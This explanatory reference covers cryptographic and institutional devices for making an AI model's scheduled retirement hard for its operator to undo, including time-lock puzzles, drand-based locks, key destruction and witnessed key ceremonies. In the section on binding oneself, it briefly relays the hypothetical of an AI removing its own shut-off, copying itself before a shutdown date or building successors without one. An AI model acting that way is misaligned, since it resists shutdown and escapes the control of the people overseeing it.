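# Technical commitment devices that make scheduled AI model retirement hard to undo

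## What would make a scheduled retirement hard to undo?

AI companies routinely take older models out of service, usually on a date they announce in advance. This leaves the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that defines it, intact, so an operator that changes its mind can load them again. A technical commitment device is something the operator sets up beforehand to make reloading difficult or impossible. There are five main candidates: time-lock encryption, which nobody should be able to open before a chosen date; destruction of the key to an encrypted copy; escrow, meaning custody by an outside party; chips that stop working when their licence runs out; and signed attestations that the operator has deleted the weights. These methods draw on cryptography, chip governance, privacy law and arms-control verification. No AI developer appears to have used any of them to bind itself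 to a retirement, so the evidence on how well they work comes mostly from other uses.

### Weights and where the copies are

A language model produces text by applying a very long series of multiplications and additions to its input. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets them. Once training ends, the weights and a comparatively short program are enough to run the model, without the training data or the training cluster.

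A model that was expensive to train can be copied for almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and crosses a ten-gigabit network link in about 27 minutes. The copy is exact, and making it doesn't change the original file.

Normal operation produces many copies of a model's weights. To answer many users at once, an operator runs many replicas, usually in more than one data centre, each with a full set of weights spread across the memory of several chips. Local disks at each site hold further copies so that a crashed replica can restart quickly, and backups hold more. Researchers keep old models on their own machines for comparison. Cloud partners may also run the model. Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, a long argument against retiring models, point out that Amazon's Bedrock service hosts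 Anthropic's models separately from Anthropic and starts dedicated instances for customers by cloning a stored image. Training the original further also produces derivative models. OpenAI's public list of shutdown dates, *Deprecations*, has separate entries for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says that a company can turn off individual servers in an emergency, but a strong system runs across many computers and can't be shut down from a single point. Binding retirement is even harder than an emergency stop because it has to deal with copies stored on disk as well as those that are running.

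### Four things called retirement

Companies use the word "retirement" for several quite different acts, and most of them leave reversal easy.

The mildest form of retirement is withdrawal from a product. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5's removal from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex for October 14, 2026. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, developers could keep using the model through the API, the programming interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Access can also differ within a single product. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex at the end of August 2026, people who signed in with a ChatGPT account lost the model, while those who signed in with an API key kept it.

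Withdrawal from the API goes further. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it announces the shutdown, and "shut down" or "sunset" once customers can no longer use it. It gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, which would require OpenAI to still have the weights.

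A company can withdraw a model from its product and its API in either order. GPT-4.5 left the API on July 14, 2025, but paying ChatGPT users kept access, with removal set for June 27, 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026). A single name can also cover several versions, so a promise to retire a model has to specify which ones it includes. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 and removed one chat version from the API a few days later, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* noted that other variants would remain, and OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the end date for one dated snapshot.

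Archiving means that the operator keeps the weights but no longer serves the model to anyone. Tessera and Janus define deprecation as the loss of public access and assume that the company preserves the weights. Anthropic has publicly committed to preserving them, which is the opposite of a commitment to make retirement hard to undo.

The remaining meaning of retirement is destruction, in which the operator erases every copy of the model or makes every copy permanently unreadable. OpenAI's definitions cover only access and don't specify what happens to the file. An operator that withdraws or archives a model still has it and can return it to service. Only destruction, or a lock that the operator cannot open, removes that ability.

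A scheduled retirement can include exceptions from the start. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ChatGPT on December 23. According to the company's notice, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, Sol would remain available after that date through an access route called Daybreak Blue, and workspaces whose processing has to stay in the United Arab Emirates could keep the related GPT-5.6 Terra for the time being. These exceptions are sensible for customers, but they leave copies running after the retirement date.

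### How much a promise is worth

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a reversal. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected strongly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says it did so because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, particularly creative ideation, and preferred the older model's conversational warmth. Techzine adds that o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also came back after complaints. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The Decoder's headline called this removal "likely for good", and outsiders can't be much more certain than that.

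OpenAI had not promised to keep GPT-4o off the market, so bringing it back did not break a promise. Little stood in the way, because OpenAI was still running the model for API customers and had nothing to retrieve or rebuild.

Anthropic made an actual pledge, though about training rather than retirement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more capable models, had included a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect from February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise was public, written and specific, but Anthropic could still rewrite it once keeping it seemed too great a disadvantage.

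Users also continue to press for reversals. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes one subscriber who was cancelling over the loss of GPT-5.6 and another who called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research. OpenAI said it would "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back" to free computing capacity, but the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Each reversal gives the next group of users a reason to try because, as Tessera and Janus point out, bringing a model back under pressure shows that pressure works. That point holds whatever one thinks of their wider case.

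### Binding oneself

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a founding work on bargaining and deterrence, argued that a party can gain by giving up options, provided the other side can see that it has done so. An army that burns the bridge behind it can credibly threaten to stand and fight, because it can no longer retreat. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) dealt with a different use of commitment devices, in which a person who expects to be tempted makes it impossible to give in. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore whatever he orders later.

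An operator may want to make a model's retirement hard to undo because its current managers do not trust their successors, or do not trust themselves under financial pressure. It may also want to convince a regulator, a rival or another government that the model is gone. These two goals have different requirements. An operator that quietly erases every copy has bound its successors, but it has given outsiders no reason to believe the model is gone.

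The closest discussion of a built-in expiry for AI is *Synthesizing Methuselah* (Gibson, 2023), which asks whether designers should give an artificial general intelligence (AGI) an internal shut-off point. Gibson uses AGI to mean a conscious artificial mind with the moral worth of a person, so his subject differs from scheduled model retirement. The shut-off would be an instruction in the system's core code to shut down irreversibly, triggered by the time since activation, the number of tasks completed, or some arbitrary marker. He does not discuss how to engineer it. He counts safety in its favour, because a system that seized power would at least have an end date. His arguments against it are that cutting short a potentially endless life harms the being concerned, and that the familiar worries about immortality, such as boredom and procrastination, may not apply to a machine. He concludes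 that the limit would be prudent but that this does not justify the harm, because the benefit goes mainly to humans.

Gibson's moral argument depends on assumptions about consciousness that today's retirement notices do not raise, but his doubts about whether the limit would hold apply directly to scheduled retirement. He notes that the AGI might remove the limit from its own programming, copy itself before the date, or design successors without one. An operator can do all of these things to its own model, and more easily. Because weights are just numbers, a date written into the file has no effect unless the software that loads the file checks it, and the operator writes that software.

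In Gibson's scheme, the designer restrains the machine. The main difference in a scheduled retirement is that the lock must restrain the operator who installs it. Many safety proposals therefore fail when applied to scheduled retirement. The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, for example, recommends a mechanical timer that cuts power to a computing cluster unless a human operator keeps resetting it. The design has some appeal against a rogue AI, and the post lists as an advantage that staff can simply reset a switch that fires by mistake. In a self-imposed retirement this is a flaw, because the staff with access are the people the switch should restrain. A commenter adds that such switches control only the machines they are installed on, so a copy moved to other hardware escapes.

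To bind the party that installs it, a commitment device has to put something out of that party's reach. Escrow puts the model file or the key in someone else's custody, and licensed chips need permission to compute that the installer doesn't control. Time-lock encryption is meant to withhold the key until enough time has passed.

There is also a case against making retirement hard to undo. Tessera and Janus object to retirement because it is wholly or partly irreversible and closes off options while much is uncertain, including the moral status of models. They are discussing models whose weights survive, and their objection is stronger when the weights are destroyed. Researchers then can't re-examine an old model when someone discovers a new kind of failure, and customers lose work that depended on it. An operator therefore needs a good reason to make retirement irreversible, such as that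 the model is dangerous, that a court or treaty requires its removal, or that someone will concede something valuable in exchange. Without such a reason, an ordinary archive is probably the better choice.

### When reversal pays

"Hard to undo" is a matter of degree, and a simple inequality makes the degree explicit. It is this reference's own test and does not come from the literature. Let V be what the operator gains by bringing the model back, c the technical cost of doing so, q the chance that somebody detects it, and L the loss if they do (fines, lost contracts, damaged trust). Reversal pays when

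V > c + qL

Suppose V is $20 million, c is $1 million, q is 0.1 and L is $100 million. The right-hand side is 1 + 0.1 × 100 = $11 million, so the operator gains $9 million by reversing. If a device raises c to $15 million and changes nothing else, the right-hand side becomes $25 million and the operator loses $5 million by reversing.

The break-even value of c in this example is $10 million. The operator could get the same deterrence by leaving c at $1 million and accepting inspections that raise q from 0.1 to 0.19. Locks and inspections are therefore partly substitutes, and an extra $10 million of technical cost deters as much as a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection. But the second result depends on detection more than it seems to. If the operator can run the model secretly on its own machines for its own staff, q may be close to zero. The right-hand side then falls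 to about $15 million, and reversal pays again despite the expensive lock.

When OpenAI openly reversed its retirement of GPT-4o, q was 1 because the company wanted customers to know. L was probably negative, since the subscribers who cared were pleased, and c was close to zero. A commitment device against open reversal has to raise c, or make L positive through a contract or law when the market doesn't.

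The cost c is that of the cheapest route back to a working model. Breaking the encryption may cost more than anyone could pay, but if a plaintext copy (one that is unencrypted and ready to run) survives in a forgotten backup, c is the cost of finding that backup. If a thief offers a leaked copy or the operator can train an equivalent model from scratch, c cannot exceed the cost of that option, however secure the lock.

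V usually falls as newer models overtake the old one, but it jumps if a successor disappoints or an emergency arises. L is limited by what the company has left to lose, so it is small for a company close to bankruptcy. The test also assumes that the attempt succeeds. If it succeeds only with probability p, the gain on the left shrinks to pV, so a lock that only sometimes stops its owner still deters to some extent.

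### The cryptographic parts

All five devices draw on a small stock of techniques.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. In the Advanced Encryption Standard, the usual method for large files, the key can be a 256-bit (32-byte) number, and no foreseeable computer could try all 2^256 possibilities. Controlling access to two terabytes of encrypted weights then only requires controlling the key, but 32 bytes fit on a slip of paper and are even easier to copy than the weights. Encryption also protects only the copies that someone has encrypted. A machine normally has to decrypt the weights into its memory to run the model, so a plaintext copy could leak from any working replica.

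That description covers symmetric encryption, where the same key encrypts and decrypts. Public-key encryption uses two linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. An operator could encrypt the weights with a custodian's public key and wipe its own plaintext copies. It would then be unable to read its own archive.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits, that serves as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash under a sound modern function. An operator can publish the hash of a model's weights today, and an inspector can later check that the file in locked storage is the same one. However, a hash cannot find near-duplicates of a file, which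 is a serious limitation for retirement. A copy with one weight rounded differently behaves the same in practice but has an unrelated hash.

The holder of a private key can use it to put a digital signature on a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key produced the signature and that the document has not changed since. A chip can verify a signed licence in this way before it starts work. If an operator signs the statement "we have deleted the weights", the signature proves that the operator made the statement, but not that the statement is true.

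A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the memory this part uses and blocks the rest of the system from reading it. It can also produce a device attestation, which is a report containing a hash of the loaded code, signed with a key the manufacturer placed in the chip. A custodian could release a decryption key only to a chip whose report matches an approved program, such as one that will not run after a certain date. Of the measures listed, this comes closest to restricting the hardware's own owner. It works only if the manufacturer protects its signing keys and the chip withstands physical attack by an owner with laboratory equipment and unlimited time.

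## Can encryption keep a retired model locked for a set time?

Time-lock encryption keeps a file closed until a chosen date and lets it be opened afterwards. Retirement requires the reverse, because the model has to run until a date and then stop. In *tlock*, Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler define the method as one that guarantees decryption becomes possible after the date, when even the person who encrypted the file can no longer prevent it.

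So a time lock can only prevent a restart before time T, once the operator has taken the model down and sealed the weights, and can't by itself end access at T. An operator might withdraw a model on January 1, 2027, lock the weights until January 1, 2032, and erase every other copy. That would suit a company that wants to keep the model for later study but expects pressure to bring it back in the first few years. In the inequality V > c + qL, the lock works mainly by giving V, the gain from reversal, time to shrink. If V halves every year, it falls from $20 million to $625,000 over five years.

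After time T, anyone with the sealed file can open it, including a thief who copied it years earlier. Gailly and colleagues describe a simple fix, which is to encrypt the file with a chosen recipient's public key before time-locking it. Opening the file then requires both waiting until T and having the recipient's private key.

### The squaring puzzle

A program that checks the date before decrypting can't keep a retired model locked, because the operator can set the computer's clock forward. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) considers two alternatives: make decryption require a long computation, or rely on outsiders to release a secret at the right time.

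Rivest and colleagues wanted a computation in which each step depends on the result of the one before, so that adding computers wouldn't speed it up. Guessing a key, the obvious long computation, doesn't meet this requirement. The operator could encrypt the weights with a short key and throw it away, leaving a future user to try every possible key, but that search can be divided perfectly among machines. A search that takes one computer five years takes 10,000 computers about four and a half hours, and AI companies own very large numbers of computers.

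They chose repeated squaring. The maker of the puzzle picks two large secret primes, p and q, and multiplies them to get n = pq. It also picks a starting number a, and sets the number of steps at t = TS, where T is the desired delay in seconds and S is the number of squarings a solver can do per second. It encrypts the file with an ordinary strong key K, and then hides K by adding a number that is slow to compute:

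C = K + a^(2^t) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The maker publishes n, a, t, C and the encrypted file, and erases everything else, including p, q and K. To recover K, a solver squares a and takes the remainder, then does the same to each result, for t squarings in all. Subtracting the last result, a^(2^t) mod n, from C gives K. A thousand machines appear to be no faster than one, because each squaring needs the previous result. Nobody has proved this, and Rivest and colleagues claimed only that they knew of no obvious way to parallelise the work to any large degree.

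Anyone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by computing φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1). By Euler's theorem, a^φ(n) ≡ 1 (mod n) as long as a shares no factor with n. Multiples of φ(n) in the exponent therefore make no difference, so the huge exponent 2^t can be replaced with e = 2^t mod φ(n).

For example, if p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77 and φ(n) = 60. With a = 2 and t = 10, the slow way takes ten squarings modulo 77, which give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The fast way divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then computes 2^4 = 16. With a realistic n of 2,048 bits and a t in the trillions, the fast way takes a few thousand multiplications, which a computer finishes in milliseconds. Without p and q, finding φ(n) is as hard as factoring n.

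### Who makes the puzzle

The maker needs the shortcut because a five-year puzzle would otherwise take five years to make. An operator that makes its own puzzle is therefore not bound by it, since it can keep p and q, or just K, and open the file at any time. It may promise to erase these secrets, but that is the same kind of promise as the promise to retire the model, and it is harder to check because the secrets fit in a few hundred bytes.

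It would help if several participants generated n jointly. Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin's *Efficient Generation of Shared RSA Keys* (1997) describes a protocol in which each participant picks a secret share of p and a secret share of q, and p and q are the sums of those shares. The participants compute n = pq without revealing their shares, test whether n is a product of exactly two primes, and start again if it isn't. If they all follow the protocol, everyone learns n, but no minority of them learns its factors. An operator that is one of several participants therefore can't take the shortcut alone if the others have no reason to help it.

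Someone still has to lock the key in the puzzle, and no participant can now compute a^(2^t) quickly alone. The participants would have to do that jointly as well, using their shares of φ(n). They would also have to choose the key so that the operator never sees it. One way is to give the operator a public key for encrypting the weights and put the matching private key in the puzzle. But public-key encryption is too slow for terabytes of data, so in practice the operator would encrypt the weights with a symmetric key of its own and use the public key only to encrypt that key. The operator could secretly keep a copy of the symmetric key and decrypt the weights early.

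Outsiders also can't tell what is in the locked file. Rivest and colleagues point out that in their scheme with outside agents, the message could be junk even if the sender had shared the key correctly. The same is true of a puzzle. If an operator promised to preserve a model and lock it for five years, then until the five years were up, nobody could confirm that the operator had preserved it.

### How long a puzzle lasts

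The best-known test is LCS35, a puzzle that Rivest set in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Solving it would open a time capsule, which Rivest estimated would take about 35 years, allowing for computers getting faster. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it after 20 years, on April 15, 2019, with roughly 80 trillion squarings on a single core of an ordinary processor. His computing time was three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, and three years and three months according to Rivest's slides, also from MIT CSAIL. A rival team called Cryptophage, led by the tech executive Simon Peffers, used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, and needed only two months, according to Gailly and colleagues. Fabrot still beat Cryptophage by about two weeks because it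 started so late, ScienceBlogs (2019) reports.

By these figures, Fabrot's processor did about 720,000 squarings a second and the FPGA about 15 million. The squarings must be done one after another, but specialised hardware can do some of the work within each one in parallel.

Suppose an operator wants a five-year lock and assumes a solver that does one million squarings a second. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so t is about 1.6 × 10^14. A machine ten times faster would open the lock in six months, and hardware as fast as Cryptophage's would open it in about four months. The operator could set t for the faster hardware instead, but then a solver with the million-a-second machine would wait 75 years, and someone might still build a faster chip. In 1996 Rivest and colleagues thought this difference in speed was tolerable because consumers' hardware was within a small constant factor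 of what intelligence agencies had. That is less reassuring when the lock is meant to restrain a company that can afford to commission its own chips.

Rivest has since set a replacement puzzle, which should take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

The lock can also last longer than intended, because the delay runs only while a computer is working on the puzzle. If nobody starts on a ten-year puzzle until year five, the answer arrives around year fifteen. This is probably why LCS35 survived as long as it did, since Fabrot began more than 16 years after Rivest published it. If an operator leaves the puzzle alone until its managers decide to bring the model back, they have to wait the full delay from that decision. But the operator can avoid this wait by running a single machine on the puzzle from day one, which costs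 very little. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles best suited to delays of under a month, and preferred outside agents where timing had to be precise.

### Locking to a future signature

In their version with agents, each agent publishes a new secret at regular intervals, and users encrypt to secrets not yet published. A user can split a key among several agents so that rebuilding it takes only a minimum number of their secrets. Gailly and colleagues built a practical system, tlock, on much the same idea.

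One method of locking a file for a set time relies on drand, software that a group of organisations called the League of Entropy uses to publish random numbers. The group jointly signs the number of the current round at fixed intervals, which are three seconds on the newer networks, and the signature serves as the random value. Anyone can work out which round will fall on a given date, so an operator who wants to lock a file for five years encrypts it to the round about 53 million after the current one.

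The mathematics uses a pairing, a function e that combines points on two elliptic curves and lets multipliers move into the exponent, so that e(xA, yB) = e(A, B)^(xy). The network has a secret number s and a public key P = sG, where G is a fixed public point. Its signature on round ρ is sH(ρ), where H turns the round number into a point on the second curve. The person encrypting picks a random number r, publishes U = rG, and scrambles the file's key with

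e(P, H(ρ))^r = e(G, H(ρ))^(rs)

When the signature appears, anyone can compute e(U, sH(ρ)), which gives the same value, and use it to unscramble the key. Only the key goes through this process, so the size of the weights doesn't matter.

Unlike a puzzle, this method follows calendar time and needs no computer running for years, and faster hardware doesn't bring the date forward. The operator never learns s, but it does know r, which alone is enough to compute the scrambling value at once. An operator that encrypts its own weights therefore still has to erase r and the file's key, so a smaller version of the problem with the puzzle-maker's secrets remains.

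The network's members generated the secret s jointly. Each holds one share, and no machine has ever held all of it. When Gailly and colleagues wrote, the League had 23 nodes run by companies, universities and foundations, and any 13 could produce a signature. An undated drand page lists 15 independent organisations. If enough members collude, they can sign any future round immediately. drand's *Security Model* describes this as the outcome to avoid at all costs, and according to slides from the IACR, the cryptographers' professional association, systems of this type cannot recover from it. The colluders could also do this secretly by giving the operator one signature, and the public sequence of random numbers would still look normal.

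As members join and leave, the network regularly gives the current ones fresh shares of the same secret, s. drand recommends doing this often because other members then reject anything a thief produces with an old share. This protects the public random numbers better than it protects a time-locked file. The secret and the public key stay the same, so enough old shares from one period can still reconstruct s, and someone opening a file in private doesn't need the other members to accept their signature. The grant milestones in Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* provide for new shares every quarter in 2026. At that rate, a five-year lock would span about 20 sets of shares, and it would hold only if enough members had actually deleted their shares from every set.

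A software bug can also let someone open the lock early. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a bug, present from June 2024 to February 2025, that let one member's machine issue commands to the others. A rogue member could have used it to expel the rest step by step, lower the number of shares required until its own were enough, and recover s. An outside audit covered the changes to the cryptography, but the bug was elsewhere in a 70,000-line rewrite. McClurg says that an attack would have been obvious to many people and that nobody carried one out on a major network. The fix began to reach members the day after one of them reported the problem. Still, for those eight months, a single member could have broken a hypothetical five-year lock without any colluders.

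A network can also shut down. The League launched one called fastnet in March 2023 and soon found that it did not comply with a technical standard. Romailler (2023), in *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`*, reports that members voted to replace it and close it that December. A later drand notice, *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*, gave users until October 31, 2024 to move. Romailler warned that files locked to a date after the shutdown would never open, because the network would not issue the signatures and the members would delete their shares. The League could not warn everyone affected because it doesn't know who uses its numbers. The plan also cut the committee from 21 nodes to 14 and the number needed for a signature from 11 to 8, which made collusion easier as the network wound down.

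A shutdown of this kind turns a retired model's temporary lock into permanent destruction if the members do delete their shares. An operator that promised researchers access in five years would then have to break that promise, though one that never wanted the model back would lose nothing.

Both kinds of lock are vulnerable to quantum computers. A large enough one could factor n, which reveals the puzzle's shortcut, and could break the signatures behind tlock. No such machine exists yet, but one could be built before a lock is due to open. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the US government has told agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030, a year before a five-year lock sealed in December 2026 would open. The same article recommends building systems whose encryption is easy to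 replace, but replacing a lock's encryption doesn't help, because the operator can keep the old sealed file and wait for a machine that can open it.

### Keys that disappear on a date

Two older designs run in the direction that retirement needs, with access first and none afterwards.

Radia Perlman's *The Ephemerizer* (2005) proposes a service that creates public keys with expiry dates. A user encrypts a file with an ordinary key, then encrypts that key with the service's public key for the chosen date. Until that date, the service helps the user recover the file's key on request, and an extra layer of encryption prevents the service from seeing it. When the date arrives, the service destroys the matching private key, which makes every copy of the files that depend on it unreadable.

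To apply this to a model, the operator would encrypt the weights on every disk and backup, and each replica would have to contact the service when it started. After the retirement date, no replica could start again. Forgotten backups would be unusable too, as long as they held only encrypted copies. This depends on the service actually erasing the private key from its hardware, and on the operator not saving the file's key, which it receives every time a replica starts. Perlman designed the system for people who want their own data to disappear, so that someone who later steals or subpoenas the files cannot read them. An operator that wants to cheat would need to save the file's key only once.

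Vanish, which Roxana Geambasu and colleagues described in *Vanish: Increasing Data Privacy with Self-Destructing Data* (2009), was designed to work without a trusted service. It encrypted a message with a random key, split the key into shares, and scattered the shares across a distributed hash table, a storage system spread over many strangers' computers. It used the table run by the Vuze file-sharing network, which had more than a million computers. Those computers discarded stored data after about eight hours, so the shares disappeared unless someone renewed them. An operator could in principle renew the shares of a model's key every eight hours while the model was in service, and stop on the retirement date.

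Scott Wolchok and colleagues broke Vanish within months, in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010). In a Sybil attack, a few machines pose as many. To avoid losing data when users went offline, Vuze copied stored items to computers near the original one in its numbering scheme, including computers that had just joined. The attackers' machines joined under one identity after another, saved whatever their new neighbours sent them, and moved to another part of the network. When a message expired, the attackers looked up its shares in their archive and rebuilt the key.

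The attack recovered the keys to more than 99% of Vanish messages. The designers of Vanish had estimated that an attack would cost about $860,000 a year, but Wolchok and colleagues put the cost at roughly $9,000. They concluded that public networks of this kind were probably not secure enough for the purpose. The method would be even less secure for a retired model. The attackers had to archive a large part of the network because they didn't know in advance which messages they would want, but an operator has the key to its own model from the start and would not need to attack anything.

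Dominique Unruh has proposed a time lock that lets the holder give up the locked data early and prove that they kept no copy, but it requires quantum states, which ordinary disks cannot store.

### Copies made before sealing

All of these schemes start from weights that the operator can read. Sealing the weights creates an encrypted file but leaves the plaintext copies on replicas, local disks and backups. If the operator keeps any of those copies, it can run the model without waiting for the lock to expire.

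Witnesses would help only a little. They could bring their own computer, watch the operator load the weights, check the hash against one published while the model was in service, and confirm that the machine erased p, q, r and K. They would then know that the sealed file was genuine and that nobody had kept its key, but not whether an unsealed copy existed elsewhere. For the seal to cover every copy, the weights would need to have always been kept inside hardware that the operator could use but not read. The operator would have to arrange that before it made the first copy, probably years before anyone set a retirement date.

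## Does destroying the key destroy the model?

Perlman's Ephemerizer relied on a service that erased a private key on a fixed date. An operator can do the same with its own equipment by keeping the weights encrypted for as long as it has them and erasing the key when it retires the model. Unlike a time lock, which eventually opens, erasing the key is permanent. This method is called cryptographic erasure, and organisations already use it to clear disks before reusing or disposing of them.

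### One small key for every copy

Consider a model with a trillion parameters stored at eight bits each, which makes a file of one terabyte. A common way to encrypt such a file is envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys:

1. The operator generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. It sends the data key to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that creates, stores and uses keys without revealing them to the machines around it. The module encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a master key that it created internally, and returns the wrapped version.
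3. The operator stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights and erases the original data key.
4. When a server needs to load the model, it sends the wrapped key to the module. The module checks that the server has permission, unwraps the data key and hands it over, and the server decrypts the weights into its memory.
5. On the retirement date, the operator has the module erase the master key.

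After step 5, nobody can unwrap the data key, and without the data key nobody can read the weights. Suppose the operator has 200 copies. Overwriting each copy at 500 megabytes a second takes about 33 minutes, and the operator has to find all 200 first. Erasing a 32-byte key takes well under a second however many copies there are, and it also makes any forgotten encrypted backups unreadable.

Each fine-tuned version can have its own data key under the same master key, so erasing the master key destroys the whole family. The family needs its own master key, because erasing a shared one would also destroy models still in service.

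Cryptographic erasure can resist quantum computers better than the time locks do. The best known quantum attack on a 256-bit AES key needs about 2^128 steps. But if the module wraps data keys with an older public-key method such as RSA, a large enough quantum computer could unwrap them long after the operator had erased the master key.

### What NIST accepts

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in September 2025, sets out when erasing a key counts as disposing of the data. This method, cryptographic erasure, can qualify as a "purge", meaning that recovery is infeasible even with the most advanced laboratory techniques. According to the July draft, it may be the only workable option for cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical disks. That would include any weights an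 operator keeps with a cloud partner.

The draft's most demanding condition for a model concerns the period before encryption. Chandramouli and Hibbard tell organisations not to rely on the method if a device held sensitive data before encryption began and nobody sanitised the device first, or if nobody knows whether this happened. Training a large model involves saving checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, over weeks or months. An operator that starts encrypting shortly before retirement therefore fails this condition. To meet it, the operator would have to encrypt every checkpoint from the beginning.

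They also require the organisation to erase every copy of the key and deal with any wrapping keys. They advise against trusting the method if someone has backed up the keys or placed them in escrow, unless the organisation is highly confident about where those keys went. Encryption software is a particular concern because it often leaves keys in ordinary files.

BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, says the final edition sets similar conditions. All the sensitive data must be encrypted with at least 128 bits of strength, and the organisation must document the operation in detail. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. NIST says the final edition also clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device are potentially acceptable.

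These rules suit an owner who wants the data gone. Chandramouli and Hibbard are mainly worried about strangers who get hold of a disk after it leaves the organisation, so they can reasonably let the organisation judge whether it has found every key. In a binding retirement, the owner itself might want the data back, so others can't rely on its judgment that every key has been found.

Reading the disk afterwards also can't show an inspector whether somebody has kept the key. Slides from SNIA (2024), a storage industry association, explain that erasing a key can disrupt a drive's error-correcting codes, which makes reads fail. A newer drive feature returns the data despite the errors, but an encrypted model file looks like random bits whether or not a copy of the key survives.

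### Where a copy of the key can survive

The weakest point is step 4, in which the module gives the data key to a server. As with the Ephemerizer, saving that key once defeats the erasure. If 100 replicas restart once a week for two years, the module hands over the key about 10,400 times. Changing the data key every month wouldn't fix this, because the operator could keep an old encrypted file and the key that opens it.

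The master key can also leave the module. Many modules let the operator mark a key as non-exportable when creating it, but the operator decides whether to do so. Even a non-exportable key usually has a backup, perhaps in a second module at another site, because a hardware failure would otherwise make everything the key protects unrecoverable. An operator could erase the key in its main module in good faith and forget the copy at its disaster-recovery site. Keeping such backups is good engineering practice, but it makes a retirement easier to undo.

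A key generated outside the module and then imported is even worse, because the original may remain on the computer that made it. SNIA's slides describe this problem for drives that receive their keys from the host computer, including the difficulty of proving that every copy is gone. For erasing a whole drive, they suggest building in a second key that the drive itself can change. An operator could similarly make decryption depend on both the imported key and one that the module created. Erasing the module's key would then be enough to prevent decryption, provided that key had never left the module.

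### Destroying a key in front of witnesses

A key ceremony is a scripted procedure in which several people create, use or destroy an important key, or watch it being done. One of the best-documented examples comes from Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the amounts people send. Before its launch in 2016, Zcash needed a set of public numbers, and the simple way to generate them also produces a private key that would let anyone who had it counterfeit the currency. NCC Group, a security firm, notes that a single trusted party could generate the numbers and destroy the key, but that the chance to counterfeit might lead that party to cheat.

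Six people in different places therefore each created one piece of the private key, used it to compute a piece of the public numbers, and then destroyed their piece of the key. The whole private key was never meant to exist anywhere. Rebuilding it would have required all six pieces, so one participant destroying their piece was enough to prevent it, even if the other five colluded.

Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* describes the precautions. Each participant bought a new computer, removed its wireless hardware before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. They moved messages to and from it on write-once DVDs, which left a permanent record, and the organisers published hashes of the messages. NCC Group, which ran one of the six stations, also tried to break into a duplicate machine. According to Fortune (2017), the organisers cut up a computer with an angle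 grinder and threw the wreckage on a fire.

Observers could compare the discs with the published hashes, read the source code and inspect the remains of the computers, but they couldn't tell whether a machine had leaked its piece before being destroyed or whether the six had staged the whole event. Electric Coin Company admits it can't prove otherwise. Todd, a Bitcoin developer and one of the six, wrote that the participants could never prove to a third party that they hadn't colluded.

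His more specific worry was that all six computers ran the same software, and he knew of no independent audit of how the organisers had built it. If each participant independently had a 20% chance of keeping a copy of their piece, the chance that all six did would be 0.2^6, or about 1 in 16,000. But if there were also a 1% chance that the shared software contained a back door, the overall risk would be about 1%, and adding participants wouldn't reduce it.

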